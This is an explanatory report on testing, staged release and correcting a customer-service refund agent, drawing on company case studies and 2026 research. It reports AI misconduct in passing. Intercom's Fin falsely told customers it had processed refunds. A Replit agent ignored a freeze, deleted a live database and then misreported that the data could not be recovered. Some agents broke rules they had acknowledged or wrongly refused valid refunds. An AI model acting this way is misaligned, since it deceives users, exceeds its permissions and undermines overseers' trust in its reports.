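| Group | Share of traffic | Scenarios | Ordinary errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Awkward | 15% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Rare | 5% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The weighted error rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.85%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7.1%, so the agent meets the 8% threshold for acting alone. If the retailer had tested only 60 scenarios in the same proportions and found the same error rates, the upper bound would have been about 10%, and the agent would have missed the threshold.

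One of the rare scenarios also reveals a serious breach. A customer who received 60 euros two weeks ago asks for another 70, and the agent pays without approval, bringing her 30-day total to 130 euros. Weighted by traffic, one breach in 100 rare scenarios comes to only five a month, but under the rule the team must still stop the release. The team changes the refund tool so that it adds up the customer's payments and rejects any that would take the total over the limit.

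The agent did not disclose personal details in any scenario. Still, 300 routine trials without a disclosure are compatible with a disclosure rate of 1%, which would mean 80 disclosures in the 8,000 routine conversations each month. The team can reduce the risk by hiding addresses from the agent, but can't eliminate it, because the agent has to read customers' orders to do its job.

After changing the tool, the team tests the new version on 600 fresh scenarios and finds a similar rate of ordinary errors and no serious breaches. The agent now meets both thresholds for working with an employee who approves every decision, but it must complete another 2,400 scenarios without a serious breach before it can act alone. At 61 cents each, these would cost about $1,500. Approving 10,000 decisions a month at four minutes each would take 667 hours, so the extra trials are worth paying for if the retailer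 can produce enough scenarios that really differ.

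## Testing every change and releasing in stages

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the retailer tested. Within weeks an engineer will want to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, or a better model will come out, and either change could break something that worked.

Many teams begin by releasing a change and watching what happens. Anthropic says it first developed its coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added formal tests later, first for narrow behaviors such as answering concisely, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The delivery company DoorDash used to try each change to its support chatbot on a small share of users, often 1%, while people read the transcripts. Gong and Bamba (2026) explain in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* that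 this became too slow as changes grew more frequent.

### One sentence, from edit to release

Suppose the refund agent has been refusing customers who ask on day 40 for refunds on parcels that never arrived. Staff have always waived the 30-day limit when the courier lost the parcel, but nobody told the agent. An engineer adds a sentence to its instructions: "The 30-day limit does not apply to lost parcels."

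The engineer first runs a small suite. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends short tests of single observable actions for this, such as whether an agent searches the web when someone asks about the weather. The retailer's small suite has 20 scenarios, run three times each, and costs about $37 at 61 cents per conversation. It covers the identity check and the refund limit, and includes two new scenarios on day 40, one with a lost parcel and one with a delivered parcel. The agent passes every trial.

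A single failure in the small suite shouldn't automatically block an edit. An agent that fails at random in 1% of trials has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 trials. Mullen and Gunderman therefore advise running tests in batches and watching the pass rate over time. The retailer can rerun a failed scenario ten times to see whether the failure repeats, but someone should read the transcript at once if the agent skipped the identity check.

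Before release, the engineer runs the full suite of 600 scenarios. In one of them, a customer whose parcel arrived weeks ago claims on day 45 that the courier lost it, and the agent pays without opening the tracking record. The small suite missed this because both of its day-40 customers told the truth. The engineer changes the sentence to "The 30-day limit does not apply if the tracking record shows that the courier lost the parcel", and the agent makes no such payment in the next full run.

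A one-sentence change can be worth testing on six hundred scenarios because small changes can have wide effects. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, warn that a tweak to any part of Dropbox's assistant can unpredictably affect the rest. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that at the digital bank Nubank, a fix to one step of a routine does not require retesting all the instructions. That makes sense while an engineer is trying out wordings, but Nubank still evaluates each version before releasing it.

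In 2024, Intercom gave its customer service agent, Fin, the full conversation instead of a summary of the customer's issue. An LLM judge then flagged far more invented statements, although the change had looked like an obvious improvement. With more context, the agent behaved more like a human employee and told customers that it had already processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing. Intercom blocked the release and took about two months to produce a version better than the old one.

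Even experienced teams often make an agent worse when they revise it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests of four revisions to a Nubank agent that handles bank cards. The original agent transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. One revision reduced this to 16.0%, while the other three raised it to between 28.8% and 34.0%. The team states in advance what a revision should improve and what result would qualify it for a live test, so it can't pick a flattering measure afterwards.

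The engineer also reruns the current version for comparison, because its old score may be out of date. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that at Airbnb, a judge's scores for the same data drift by about 1% between runs, while real improvements are often only 1% to 3%. Airbnb therefore stores each verdict and reuses it when the same output appears again. This makes results repeatable, but it also repeats any wrong verdict.

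Finally, one person should decide whether to release a version. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, recommends setting the conditions for release at the start and naming a person to settle disputes about what counts as good behaviour. *AI Application Operations* (2026) ties such decisions to accountability for business outcomes. At the retailer, that suggests the head of returns rather than an engineer, because she is accountable for the refund budget. She needs a list of the edits, the scenarios whose results changed, and the transcripts of new failures. Fin's team has standing rules against knowingly releasing a version that resolves fewer conversations or invents more statements. It has also held back versions that resolved more conversations but handed customers over to staff badly.

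### How a better model can break a working agent

Engineers gradually fit an agent's instructions to a particular model, adding a sentence when the model gets something wrong and leaving out whatever it does unprompted. A more capable model may not do the same things without being told.

When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model answered customers without first looking up their data. GPT-4.1 had done the lookup without being told to, but GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly, and none required it. After Gupta and colleagues added an instruction to do the lookup, the GPT-5 version did better than the old one on nearly every check and with live customers.

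DoorDash had a similar problem with its shopping assistant. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores dropped sharply at first. The new model sometimes sent a search tool a structured object where the tool required plain text, and it needed explicit instructions for things Sonnet had inferred, such as using a shop's exact name. After the team corrected the inputs and the instructions, the scores matched Sonnet's. In live use, the assistant's response time fell by 35%, with no loss in the quality measures.

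The refund agent could fail in the same way. If its instructions say "check the order before paying", the old model may also check the purchase date, while the new one confirms only that the order exists and pays on day 50. The retailer should therefore run the new model with the old instructions first, sort the failures, and repair the instructions before judging the model. Girme and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time. Running the old model with the repaired instructions is also worthwhile, because clearer wording may help both models, and the retailer would otherwise attribute the whole improvement to the new one.

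A new model can also do better on one check and much worse on another. Alcobaça and colleagues tested 29 configurations of the card agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2, the model in use. But it failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team reduced these failures by revising the instructions, then tried the model on live customers. The share who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not measurably change. A similar gain could mislead the retailer, because fewer customers would also ask for a person if the agent paid everyone.

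Tests can also fail to show that a new model is better. Qodo, a start-up whose software reviews code, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. The company had to build new tests to measure those gains. Anthropic, which sells the models, says that teams with tests can upgrade in days while others need weeks. Days may be optimistic. DoorDash published its account of the completed switch about six weeks after the new model came out.

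### Do simulated scores predict live ones?

Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and live results for four versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. They graded 1,000 live and 250 simulated conversations per version with the same five checks. They used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, and built a simple simulator from two prompts, one for the customer and one for the tools. The table gives the average failure rate across the five checks.

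| Version | Live | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but put versions 1 and 3 in the wrong order. Its correlation with the live scores was 0.74, compared with −0.09 for the simple simulator. With only four versions, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.74, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Two of the co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

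Both simulators missed the live failure rate by about 5.7 points on average. The simple one was closer for the first three versions, but it rated version 4, the best version, as the worst. A company that had checked the simple simulator against only the first three versions would have trusted it and rejected version 4.

Snowglobe also got the size of some changes wrong. Between versions 1 and 2, the live failure rate rose by 2.9 points and the simulated rate by 22.5 points. Its simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, while real ones wrote 19. Alcobaça and colleagues accept these mismatches because they use simulation only to screen out clearly worse versions, and leave small differences between versions to live tests.

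Other evidence from companies is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Gong and Bamba report that DoorDash's chatbot passed 46% of 302 simulated conversations to a person, compared with 44% of 175 live ones. The simulation took five minutes and the live test took seven hours. But with samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to +11 percentage points, and even equal rates wouldn't prove that the same kinds of customers reached a person. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoorDash cut its chatbot's invented statements by 90% in simulation and that the result carried over to live use, but it gives no live figure.

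Gupta and colleagues compared a baseline and ten later versions, and found that versions with fewer failures in offline tests also did better with live customers. The best two had failure rates 20 to 25 points below the baseline and raised a satisfaction score by 37 points. Part of this pattern was predictable, because the baseline could only search help articles and transfer customers, while later versions could track and reissue cards. Nubank also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how those would have done with live customers.

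Simulated customers seem particularly poor at predicting how much a change will affect people's behaviour. *UserArena* (2026) used several simulators to rerun a live test of two ways of ranking products. The best specialised simulator reproduced 71% of the real effect on clicks, another reproduced 0.4%, and two GPT-6 models overestimated it. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) applied simulated customers to 67 past comparisons of marketing material. They predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, but they tended to predict improvement, and most of the real effects were improvements. Both studies concern shopping and advertising, but a retailer that wants to know how many customers will accept a voucher faces the same difficulty.

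### The stages after simulation

Simulated results are only a rough guide, so the retailer should release the new version of the refund agent to real customers in stages, and decide beforehand what would stop the release at each stage.

| Stage | What it shows that simulation cannot | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How the agent handles real messages and real records | It would have made a serious breach, or it often lacks data that staff have |
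| Small share of traffic | How customers respond to the agent, and whether real payments work | One serious breach, or ordinary errors above the threshold |
| Controlled comparison | How much the change affects customers and costs | More customers have to write again, or refund costs rise without a good reason |
| Full release and monitoring | Rare cases, and changes over time | A serious breach, or a steady rise in errors |

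In *shadow mode*, employees handle the customers while the agent receives the same messages and records what it would have done. It can look up orders, but its refund tool makes no payments. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) says that this exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. At the retailer, a parcel might still be marked "in transit" after the courier has phoned an employee to admit losing it. The employee grants the refund, but the agent sees only the tracking record and proposes refusing it. A simulated database wouldn't contain that mistake unless somebody already knew about it.

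Shadow mode can test only the agent's next step, because the customer replies to the employee and nobody learns how she would have reacted to the agent. When the agent and the employee disagree, someone also has to judge who was right, since the employee may have been wrong. If they disagree in 120 of 1,000 conversations, reading those 120 at four minutes each takes eight hours.

Next, the agent answers a small share of customers itself, but an employee still approves its decisions until it meets the threshold for acting alone. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. Fin's team sometimes runs a change invisibly first, at 0%, to check for errors and delays before raising it to 1%. For the retailer, 1% is only 100 conversations a month, and a breach that occurs in 1% of conversations would have a 37% chance of not appearing in a month. A 10% share would produce about ten such breaches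 a month, so the retailer would find the problem within days.

A controlled comparison, or A/B test, assigns customers at random to the old version or the new one, so any difference in results comes from the change or from chance. For automatic controllers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends A/B testing only after shadow mode, because the new system acts on real cases during the test. Suppose 8% of the retailer's customers write again within a week about the same refund. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6%, the retailer needs about 2,550 conversations with each version, which together make up half a month's traffic. Detecting a fall to 7% would take more than two months. Fin's team sets the sample size and the main measure in advance and runs tests in whole weeks, because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's.

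The main measure can mislead even in a well-run comparison. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing every hard case to staff, and Fin's team notes that making staff harder to reach raises the resolution rate. The retailer should therefore look at repeat contacts, handovers and refund costs together.

After full release, the retailer keeps grading live conversations with the same checks it used in simulation. DoorDash used to learn about its shopping assistant from roughly one employee report a day, and now grades 2,000 sessions a day automatically. Grading all 10,000 of the retailer's monthly conversations would cost about $200, at two cents each. The retailer should also rerun the full suite from time to time even if it has changed nothing itself, because model providers release new versions and the documents that a system relies on change (*Risk-based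 test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026).

A company that stops a release needs a way to return to the previous version. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a product that lists every edit in a release and lets a company pause the rollout. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends keeping full records of the agent's runs for at least as long as the rollout lasts. The retailer will need these records because returning to the old version doesn't recover money already paid out. If the new version overpaid customers for three days, someone has to find those customers and decide whether to ask for repayment.

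### From a live failure to a new scenario

In the second week, the agent refunds a customer on day 41 because the tracking record says "returned to sender", which it reads as lost. The parcel went back because the customer had given the wrong address. The retailer turns this case into a scenario as follows:

1. The returns department decides what the agent should have done. It chooses a handover to a person, because the retailer has the goods back.
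2. An engineer searches the records for other parcels with the same status and finds six more refunds.
3. The engineer copies the relevant records into the test database, replaces the personal details, and writes a simulated customer with the same goal and knowledge.
4. The version now in use runs through the scenario ten times. If it never repeats the mistake, the scenario is missing whatever caused it.
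5. The engineer changes the instructions and runs the scenario again, together with one where the courier really did lose the parcel. The full suite follows before release.

DoorDash's shopping assistant went through a similar cycle. Daily grading showed that it was increasingly using software terms such as "fetch" and "in parallel" with shoppers. Xu and colleagues separated the assistant's internal instructions from its rules for talking to customers, then tested it on the scenarios most prone to the problem, where the rate of such language fell by 11%. A broader test found no new faults, and live grading after release confirmed the improvement.

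Some reported failures don't belong in the test suite. Xu and colleagues found that a sizable share came from the test system itself, usually because the judge wrongly reported a failure or the transcript was incomplete. Changing the agent in response to such reports could make it worse.

### Keeping the suite useful

A test suite needs an owner. Otherwise, when a policy changes, staff may update the agent but not the tests. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the scenarios. A retailer with one agent could ask an engineer to maintain the test environment and the returns department to own the scenarios.

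How much work testing takes depends on when the company starts. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, started after the agent was in wide use. In three months they built a system that runs the agent, analyses the code it writes, operates the finished apps in a browser and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed instructions. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from grading by hand to LLM judges that people periodically recalibrate. It keeps one test suite for measuring quality and another for regression testing.

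Running the tests is fairly cheap. With 40 edits and four releases a month, the retailer would spend about $1,460 on the small suite and $2,930 on running the full suite with both the old and new versions. DoorDash's standard run of 50 scenarios with eight trials each takes about 20 minutes, while a developer would need more than six hours to hold those 400 conversations by hand. Airbnb saves money by reusing stored results, since more than half of its outputs were identical across the versions it compared. The refund agent would save less this way, because two long conversations rarely match word for word.

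As the agent improves, the suite runs out of scenarios that could show further progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, the best scores rose from 30% to over 80% within a year. Anthropic warns that when scores are this high, large improvements look small because only the hardest tasks remain.

Repeatedly tuning an agent against the same tests can make its score meaningless sooner. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a model rewrite an agent's instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else breaks. This saves work but risks overfitting, so the retailer should check such changes on its held-out scenarios. It should also compare the suite's results with live results after each release. If the suite's pass rate climbs from 90% to 97% over five releases while the live error rate stays at 6%, the team has mostly been improving its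 test score, and the suite needs new scenarios from recent conversations.

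## How feedback from a manager changes people and agents

In the third week after release, the head of returns reads a conversation about a 45-euro scarf. A woman had returned the scarf, a present from her aunt, with the gift receipt. The agent checked the receipt and transferred the money to her bank account. The retailer has always given gift recipients vouchers so that nobody who finds a gift receipt can turn it into money, but nobody had written this rule down. The head of returns corrects the agent: "Do not refund gift recipients in cash."

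### What an employee adds to the sentence

An employee who hears this correction can work out how to apply it. He knows that an online shop has no till, so "cash" must mean any payment of money. Although the conversation was about a scarf, he will apply the rule to wedding presents too. He will still refund the aunt, because she paid. If a gift recipient returns a heater that caught fire, he will ask whether the rule still holds. He will remember the correction next week, and if he ignores it, he will have to explain why.

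The manager is relying on the employee to share background knowledge, generalise from a single case, ask questions, remember the correction and be accountable. A current model can do some of this during a conversation. It would probably work out what "cash" means, and it can ask about the heater if the software gives it a way to reach the head of returns. But it won't remember the correction afterwards unless someone arranges for it to, and it has no job or reputation to lose.

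### How well feedback works on people

Feedback to people is less reliable than the scarf example suggests. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons, with 23,663 observations, between people who received feedback and people who didn't. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. But in 38% of the comparisons, feedback made it worse.

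Chance explains only some of the negative results. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, about one in ten comparisons of that size would still come out negative, well below the 38% that did. Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task, for example by showing the right answer, and can hurt when it directs attention to the person. Many of the comparisons came from laboratory tasks and tests, so 38% is not the rate at which managers' corrections make performance worse.

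Later work also found that feedback helps on average, but that its effects vary a lot. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of students and found an average effect of 0.48, with larger effects for feedback that contained more information. Results from workplaces are weaker. *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?* (Smither, London and Reilly, 2005) pooled 24 studies that followed employees after supervisors, colleagues and subordinates had rated them, and found generally small improvements.

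None of this measures how often employees follow a clear rule after hearing it once. They probably do so much more often than these averages suggest, because they only have to know the rule, not get better at the job. But a manager who wants gift recipients to get vouchers should talk about the vouchers rather than the employee's carelessness.

### Four places to keep a correction

A model's learned parameters, or *weights*, normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the agent will give the next gift recipient money too unless someone stores the correction. People commonly store it in one of four places.

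An engineer can add the sentence to the agent's instructions. All 10,000 monthly conversations then include it, although only a few involve gifts. One extra sentence does little harm, but with one correction a week, the instructions would contain about a hundred after two years, and some would contradict others.

A *rule file* keeps each correction as a separate entry with its conditions, exceptions, author and date. The entry for the scarf could require the agent to offer a voucher when the customer did not pay for the order, but still allow the buyer a refund to the original card. The software can load the whole file or only the entries that apply. Writing the entry takes more work than copying the sentence, because someone has to state what the employee would have understood.

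*Retrieved memory* is a database that the software searches by meaning. The software turns each stored correction and the customer's message into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and fetches the corrections whose numbers are closest to the message's. It will probably find the right correction if the customer writes "I got this scarf as a present", but it may miss it if the customer writes "The scarf is too short, can I return it?", even though the order is in the aunt's name.

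Retraining changes the agent's weights, so it no longer needs a reminder. The retailer would need many example conversations rather than one sentence, including some in which the buyer rightly gets money back. Training can also damage other behaviour, and nobody can find the rule in the weights and delete it. The retailer would have to repeat the training when it switched to a new model.

Suppose 200 conversations a month involve gift recipients who want money. If the search finds the correction in 80% of them, and the agent follows it in 90% of those, then 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144 recipients get vouchers and 56 get money. If the correction were in the instructions, the agent would always have it, but following it 90% of the time would still mean paying 20 recipients, which a better search can't prevent.

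### Do agents follow the corrections they have?

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this gap between having a correction and following it. They collected 32 long transcripts in which one person worked with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases where an agent had done something that the user corrected. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, for example on whether the agent cleaned up temporary files. They removed the relevant preference from each task and supplied it in different ways to six models:

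| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No stored corrections | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no real difference. Agents often acknowledged a rule, or repeated it in their plan, and then didn't follow it. Checks helped because the software compared the agent's work with the rule and could send the work back. In the scarf case, such a check would compare the customer's name with the buyer's before any money was sent.

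All the corrections came from one user, so the percentages may not apply to other people's rules. In a larger test, simulated users corrected agents during a learning phase, and the researchers then gave the agents new tasks without corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark where information changes during the task, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 55.5% of rounds when it had the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2% when it also had checks. On travel planning, the figures were 14.1% and 12.6%, so checks added little where written rules already worked well.

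*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) reports much higher compliance. Its 71 scenarios cover customer support and financial analysis. In each one, an agent does a task with simulated tools and receives corrections about one company. The scenarios test whether an agent applies those corrections to a different company. A GPT-4 judge and some programmed checks scored five runs of each scenario.

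| Kind of memory | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Factual memory (Mem0 and Zep) | 12% and 15% |
| Procedural memory (AWM and Memp) | 34% and 49% |
| Search through raw logs | 55% |
| Decision Context | 95% |

Decision Context turns corrections into commands, whereas factual memory systems store things like a customer's preferred language and procedural ones store ways of doing a task. The software groups a user's repeated corrections of the same behaviour until the user accepts the result. A model then writes one short rule and identifies the step at which the rule would have prevented the mistake. In the scarf example, that step is the order lookup, which shows that someone else paid. When a later conversation reaches a similar step, the software adds the rule to the text the agent reads, even if the customer never mentions a gift.

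These rules were also short. The system added an average of 159 tokens per query, compared with 1,705 for the search through raw logs.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule, but compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested. They suggest that a model which knows the reason may judge the rule for itself and sometimes override it. For an employee, the reason is often the most useful part, because it also helps with cases the rule doesn't mention. A benchmark that mainly scores obedience to stated rules barely measures that benefit.

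A retailer would probably see a figure lower than 95%. The same team built the system, the scenarios and the scoring rubrics, and adapted the two procedural systems for the comparison. The team also notes that Mem0 and Zep might do better with other settings. Some categories have very few scenarios, such as the three on how far a correction should generalise. The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of wording rules as commands from the effect of delivering them at the right step.

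An agent may not follow a correction even when it is still in the agent's context. Vahdat and Vaezipoor left the original conversation in context on 54 of the scenarios, and compliance was 69%. Adding the compiled rules raised it to 90%. Part of the shortfall came from scenarios where the agent had to learn from failed tool calls that nobody had commented on.

### When a stored lesson makes the agent worse

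Criticism can't discourage an agent in the way Kluger and DeNisi describe, but a stored lesson can still lower its performance. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) gave an agent feedback on a task it had failed until its work was accepted. They then gave it a related task under three conditions: with no record of the first task, with the record of the failure, or with the record that included the correction.

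| Related task | No record | Failure only | Failure and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and consulting workflows | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| Banking, law and consulting documents | 47% | 45% | 45% |

In the workflow tasks, the agent did worse with the uncorrected record than with no record. Correcting the record turned 46 failures into successes, but the agent had also succeeded without a record in 22 of those cases, so there the correction only undid the harm caused by the bad record. A team that compared an agent's results before and after correcting its memory, without also testing an agent that had no memory, would overestimate how much the memory helped.

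The difference between the two kinds of work seems to depend on what agents carry over from earlier tasks. In the workflows, agents learned to open a ticket, act and then close it, which was also right in the next case. In one of the document tasks, an earlier user had approved a method for discounting future income. The new request specified a different method, but the agent calculated both and chose the one the earlier user had approved.

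The refund agent could make the same mistake with the scarf. Suppose it stores the corrected conversation, and the aunt later asks for a refund on another present, which her niece never opened. The agent finds "gift" and "voucher" in its memory and refuses to refund the aunt's card. The retailer should therefore add both the aunt's and the niece's requests as regression tests before the correction goes live.

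Agents can also draw lessons from their own work without a manager. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system at IBM in which an agent writes one to three short lessons after each task and merges similar ones into guidelines. They tested it mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments.

The best number of guidelines depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191. With the guidelines condensed into 12 rules, it completed only 82.7%, because most of the value was in lessons that had come up just once. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for the task. A manager who condenses a rule file may therefore remove the useful lessons, while a weak model may do better if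 the software selects rules for it.

A guideline can be wrong even when many runs have produced it independently. One such guideline told the agent to keep loading pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the real limit was 5, so it stopped after the first page. An engineer had to reword the guideline by hand. If the refund agent read only the first page of a customer's past refunds, it could miss 60 euros of them and exceed the 100-euro limit.

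IBM also tested 12 guidelines on 40 of the τ-bench shop scenarios. Average success rose from 51.7% to 55.8%, and pass^3 from 27.5% to 32.5%. Jayaram and colleagues consider these gains too small to distinguish from noise. In an earlier trial, memory had seemed to have no effect, but the team later found that one part of the software never saved any lessons. After storing a correction, the retailer should check that it was saved.

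A bad lesson may come back after someone deletes it, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how. Suppose the agent turns the scarf correction into the note "gift recipients get nothing back" and refuses several people. The head of returns deletes the note, but the refusals stay in the records. The next time the software summarises past conversations, it finds a pattern of refusals and writes the note again. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but these don't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

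In tests by Wang and colleagues, stored lessons sometimes made agents much worse. With the Llama-4-Scout model, an agent without memory completed 29.3% of simulated household tasks, while one that used ExpeL, an earlier system for storing lessons, completed 7.2%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, ExpeL raised the success rate from 70.4% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues propose storing only the records of past tasks, writing fresh guidance from them for each new task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. With this method, agents completed 54.7% of tasks using Llama-4-Scout and 96.0% using Qwen3-Coder-Next.

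That can be reconciled with Decision Context, which keeps its rules, because a rule stated by a manager carries her authority, while a lesson an agent draws from its own history is a guess. The retailer can keep the manager's exact words, with her name and the date, and treat the agent's own conclusions as disposable. It should also mark the mistaken refusals in the records so that no agent learns from them.

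### A stated instruction is not an enforced limit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

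The agent had the instruction, so better memory would not have helped. It also had permission to delete the database, and nothing in the software removed that permission during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The company also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. With those limits, an agent that ignores a freeze can do much less damage.

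The scarf correction can also become a limit. If the refund tool sends money only to the card or account that paid for the order, no gift recipient can receive money through it, whether or not the agent follows the written rule. This would block all 20 payments that the agent still made with the sentence in its instructions. But the agent might then send the 45 euros to the aunt's card, so it still needs the written rule to offer a voucher. Someone also has to handle exceptions such as the burnt heater.

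### Weekly coaching at Asymbl

Some companies already give their agents regular feedback. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One* describes Asymbl, a company with about 170 employees and 200 agents. One of the agents, Teddy, reads emails from potential customers, decides which are promising and tries to arrange meetings with a salesperson. Every week, the sales staff go through Teddy's emails line by line and comment on tone, empathy and when to bring in a person. When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the failed session and edits the agent's script, the instructions that control how it reasons and acts.

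The weekly meeting resembles coaching, but the lasting change is an edit to a file. Sometimes Asymbl changes the process instead. When an agent that compiles the chief executive's weekly briefing left out new data, the company added checks by people and other agents before the briefing goes out. This fix is more like Replit's repair than a conversation with an employee.

One advantage of the routine over thumbs-up buttons is that the reviewers know the job. Nancy Xu of Salesforce points out that users come to get work done, not to teach the agent.

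Salesforce sells the platform that Teddy runs on, and the reported results, including a 3,789% return on Teddy, are Asymbl's own figures. The article shows that a company can organise weekly feedback, but it gives no error rates from before and after the coaching, so it doesn't show whether the feedback works. Teddy also handles more than a thousand leads a week. Reading just one email to each lead, at one minute per email, would take about 17 hours, and how much of an agent's work supervisors see affects what they can correct.

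### Can agents learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks written corrections can't replace the way employees learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show, for example by tidying transcripts and picking clips. Patel rated the results 5 out of 10 and said they didn't improve because "there's no way to give a model high level feedback". A model could pick up Patel's style within a session after a few rewritten paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

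In an essay, Patel compares giving feedback to an LLM agent to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil play until her first mistake, sending her away, and giving written notes to the next pupil, who has never played. Nobody will play well from reading the notes, however good they become. Patel's human editors improved by noticing many small things that nobody had written down. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

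Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but saw the difference as one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, could do the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than a lack of learning on the job limits agents in most useful work.

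In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz called much of the problem a "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save them and start every session with them. If a coding agent keeps undoing an improvement because it has forgotten the reason for it, a comment in the code can explain the reason. Mowshowitz also pointed out that people invest a lot in employees, some of whom take years to become worth the investment, and he was inclined to bet against Patel's 2032 date.

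The 2026 experiments support part of each position. Saved corrections change later behaviour, which favours Mowshowitz, but agents given the right rule still often broke it. The experiments also mostly tested rules that fit in a sentence, such as "Do not refund gift recipients in cash." Knowing when an upset customer wants an apology and when she just wants her money is harder to put into words, like playing the saxophone, and an agent will probably learn more about it from examples than from rules.

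People at Anthropic expected faster progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". The researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI overall. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because it will soon automate AI research. But Patel's complaint about learning has not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems "but it can't be my video editor". Patel now expects automated research, rather than better notes, to supply the missing ability.

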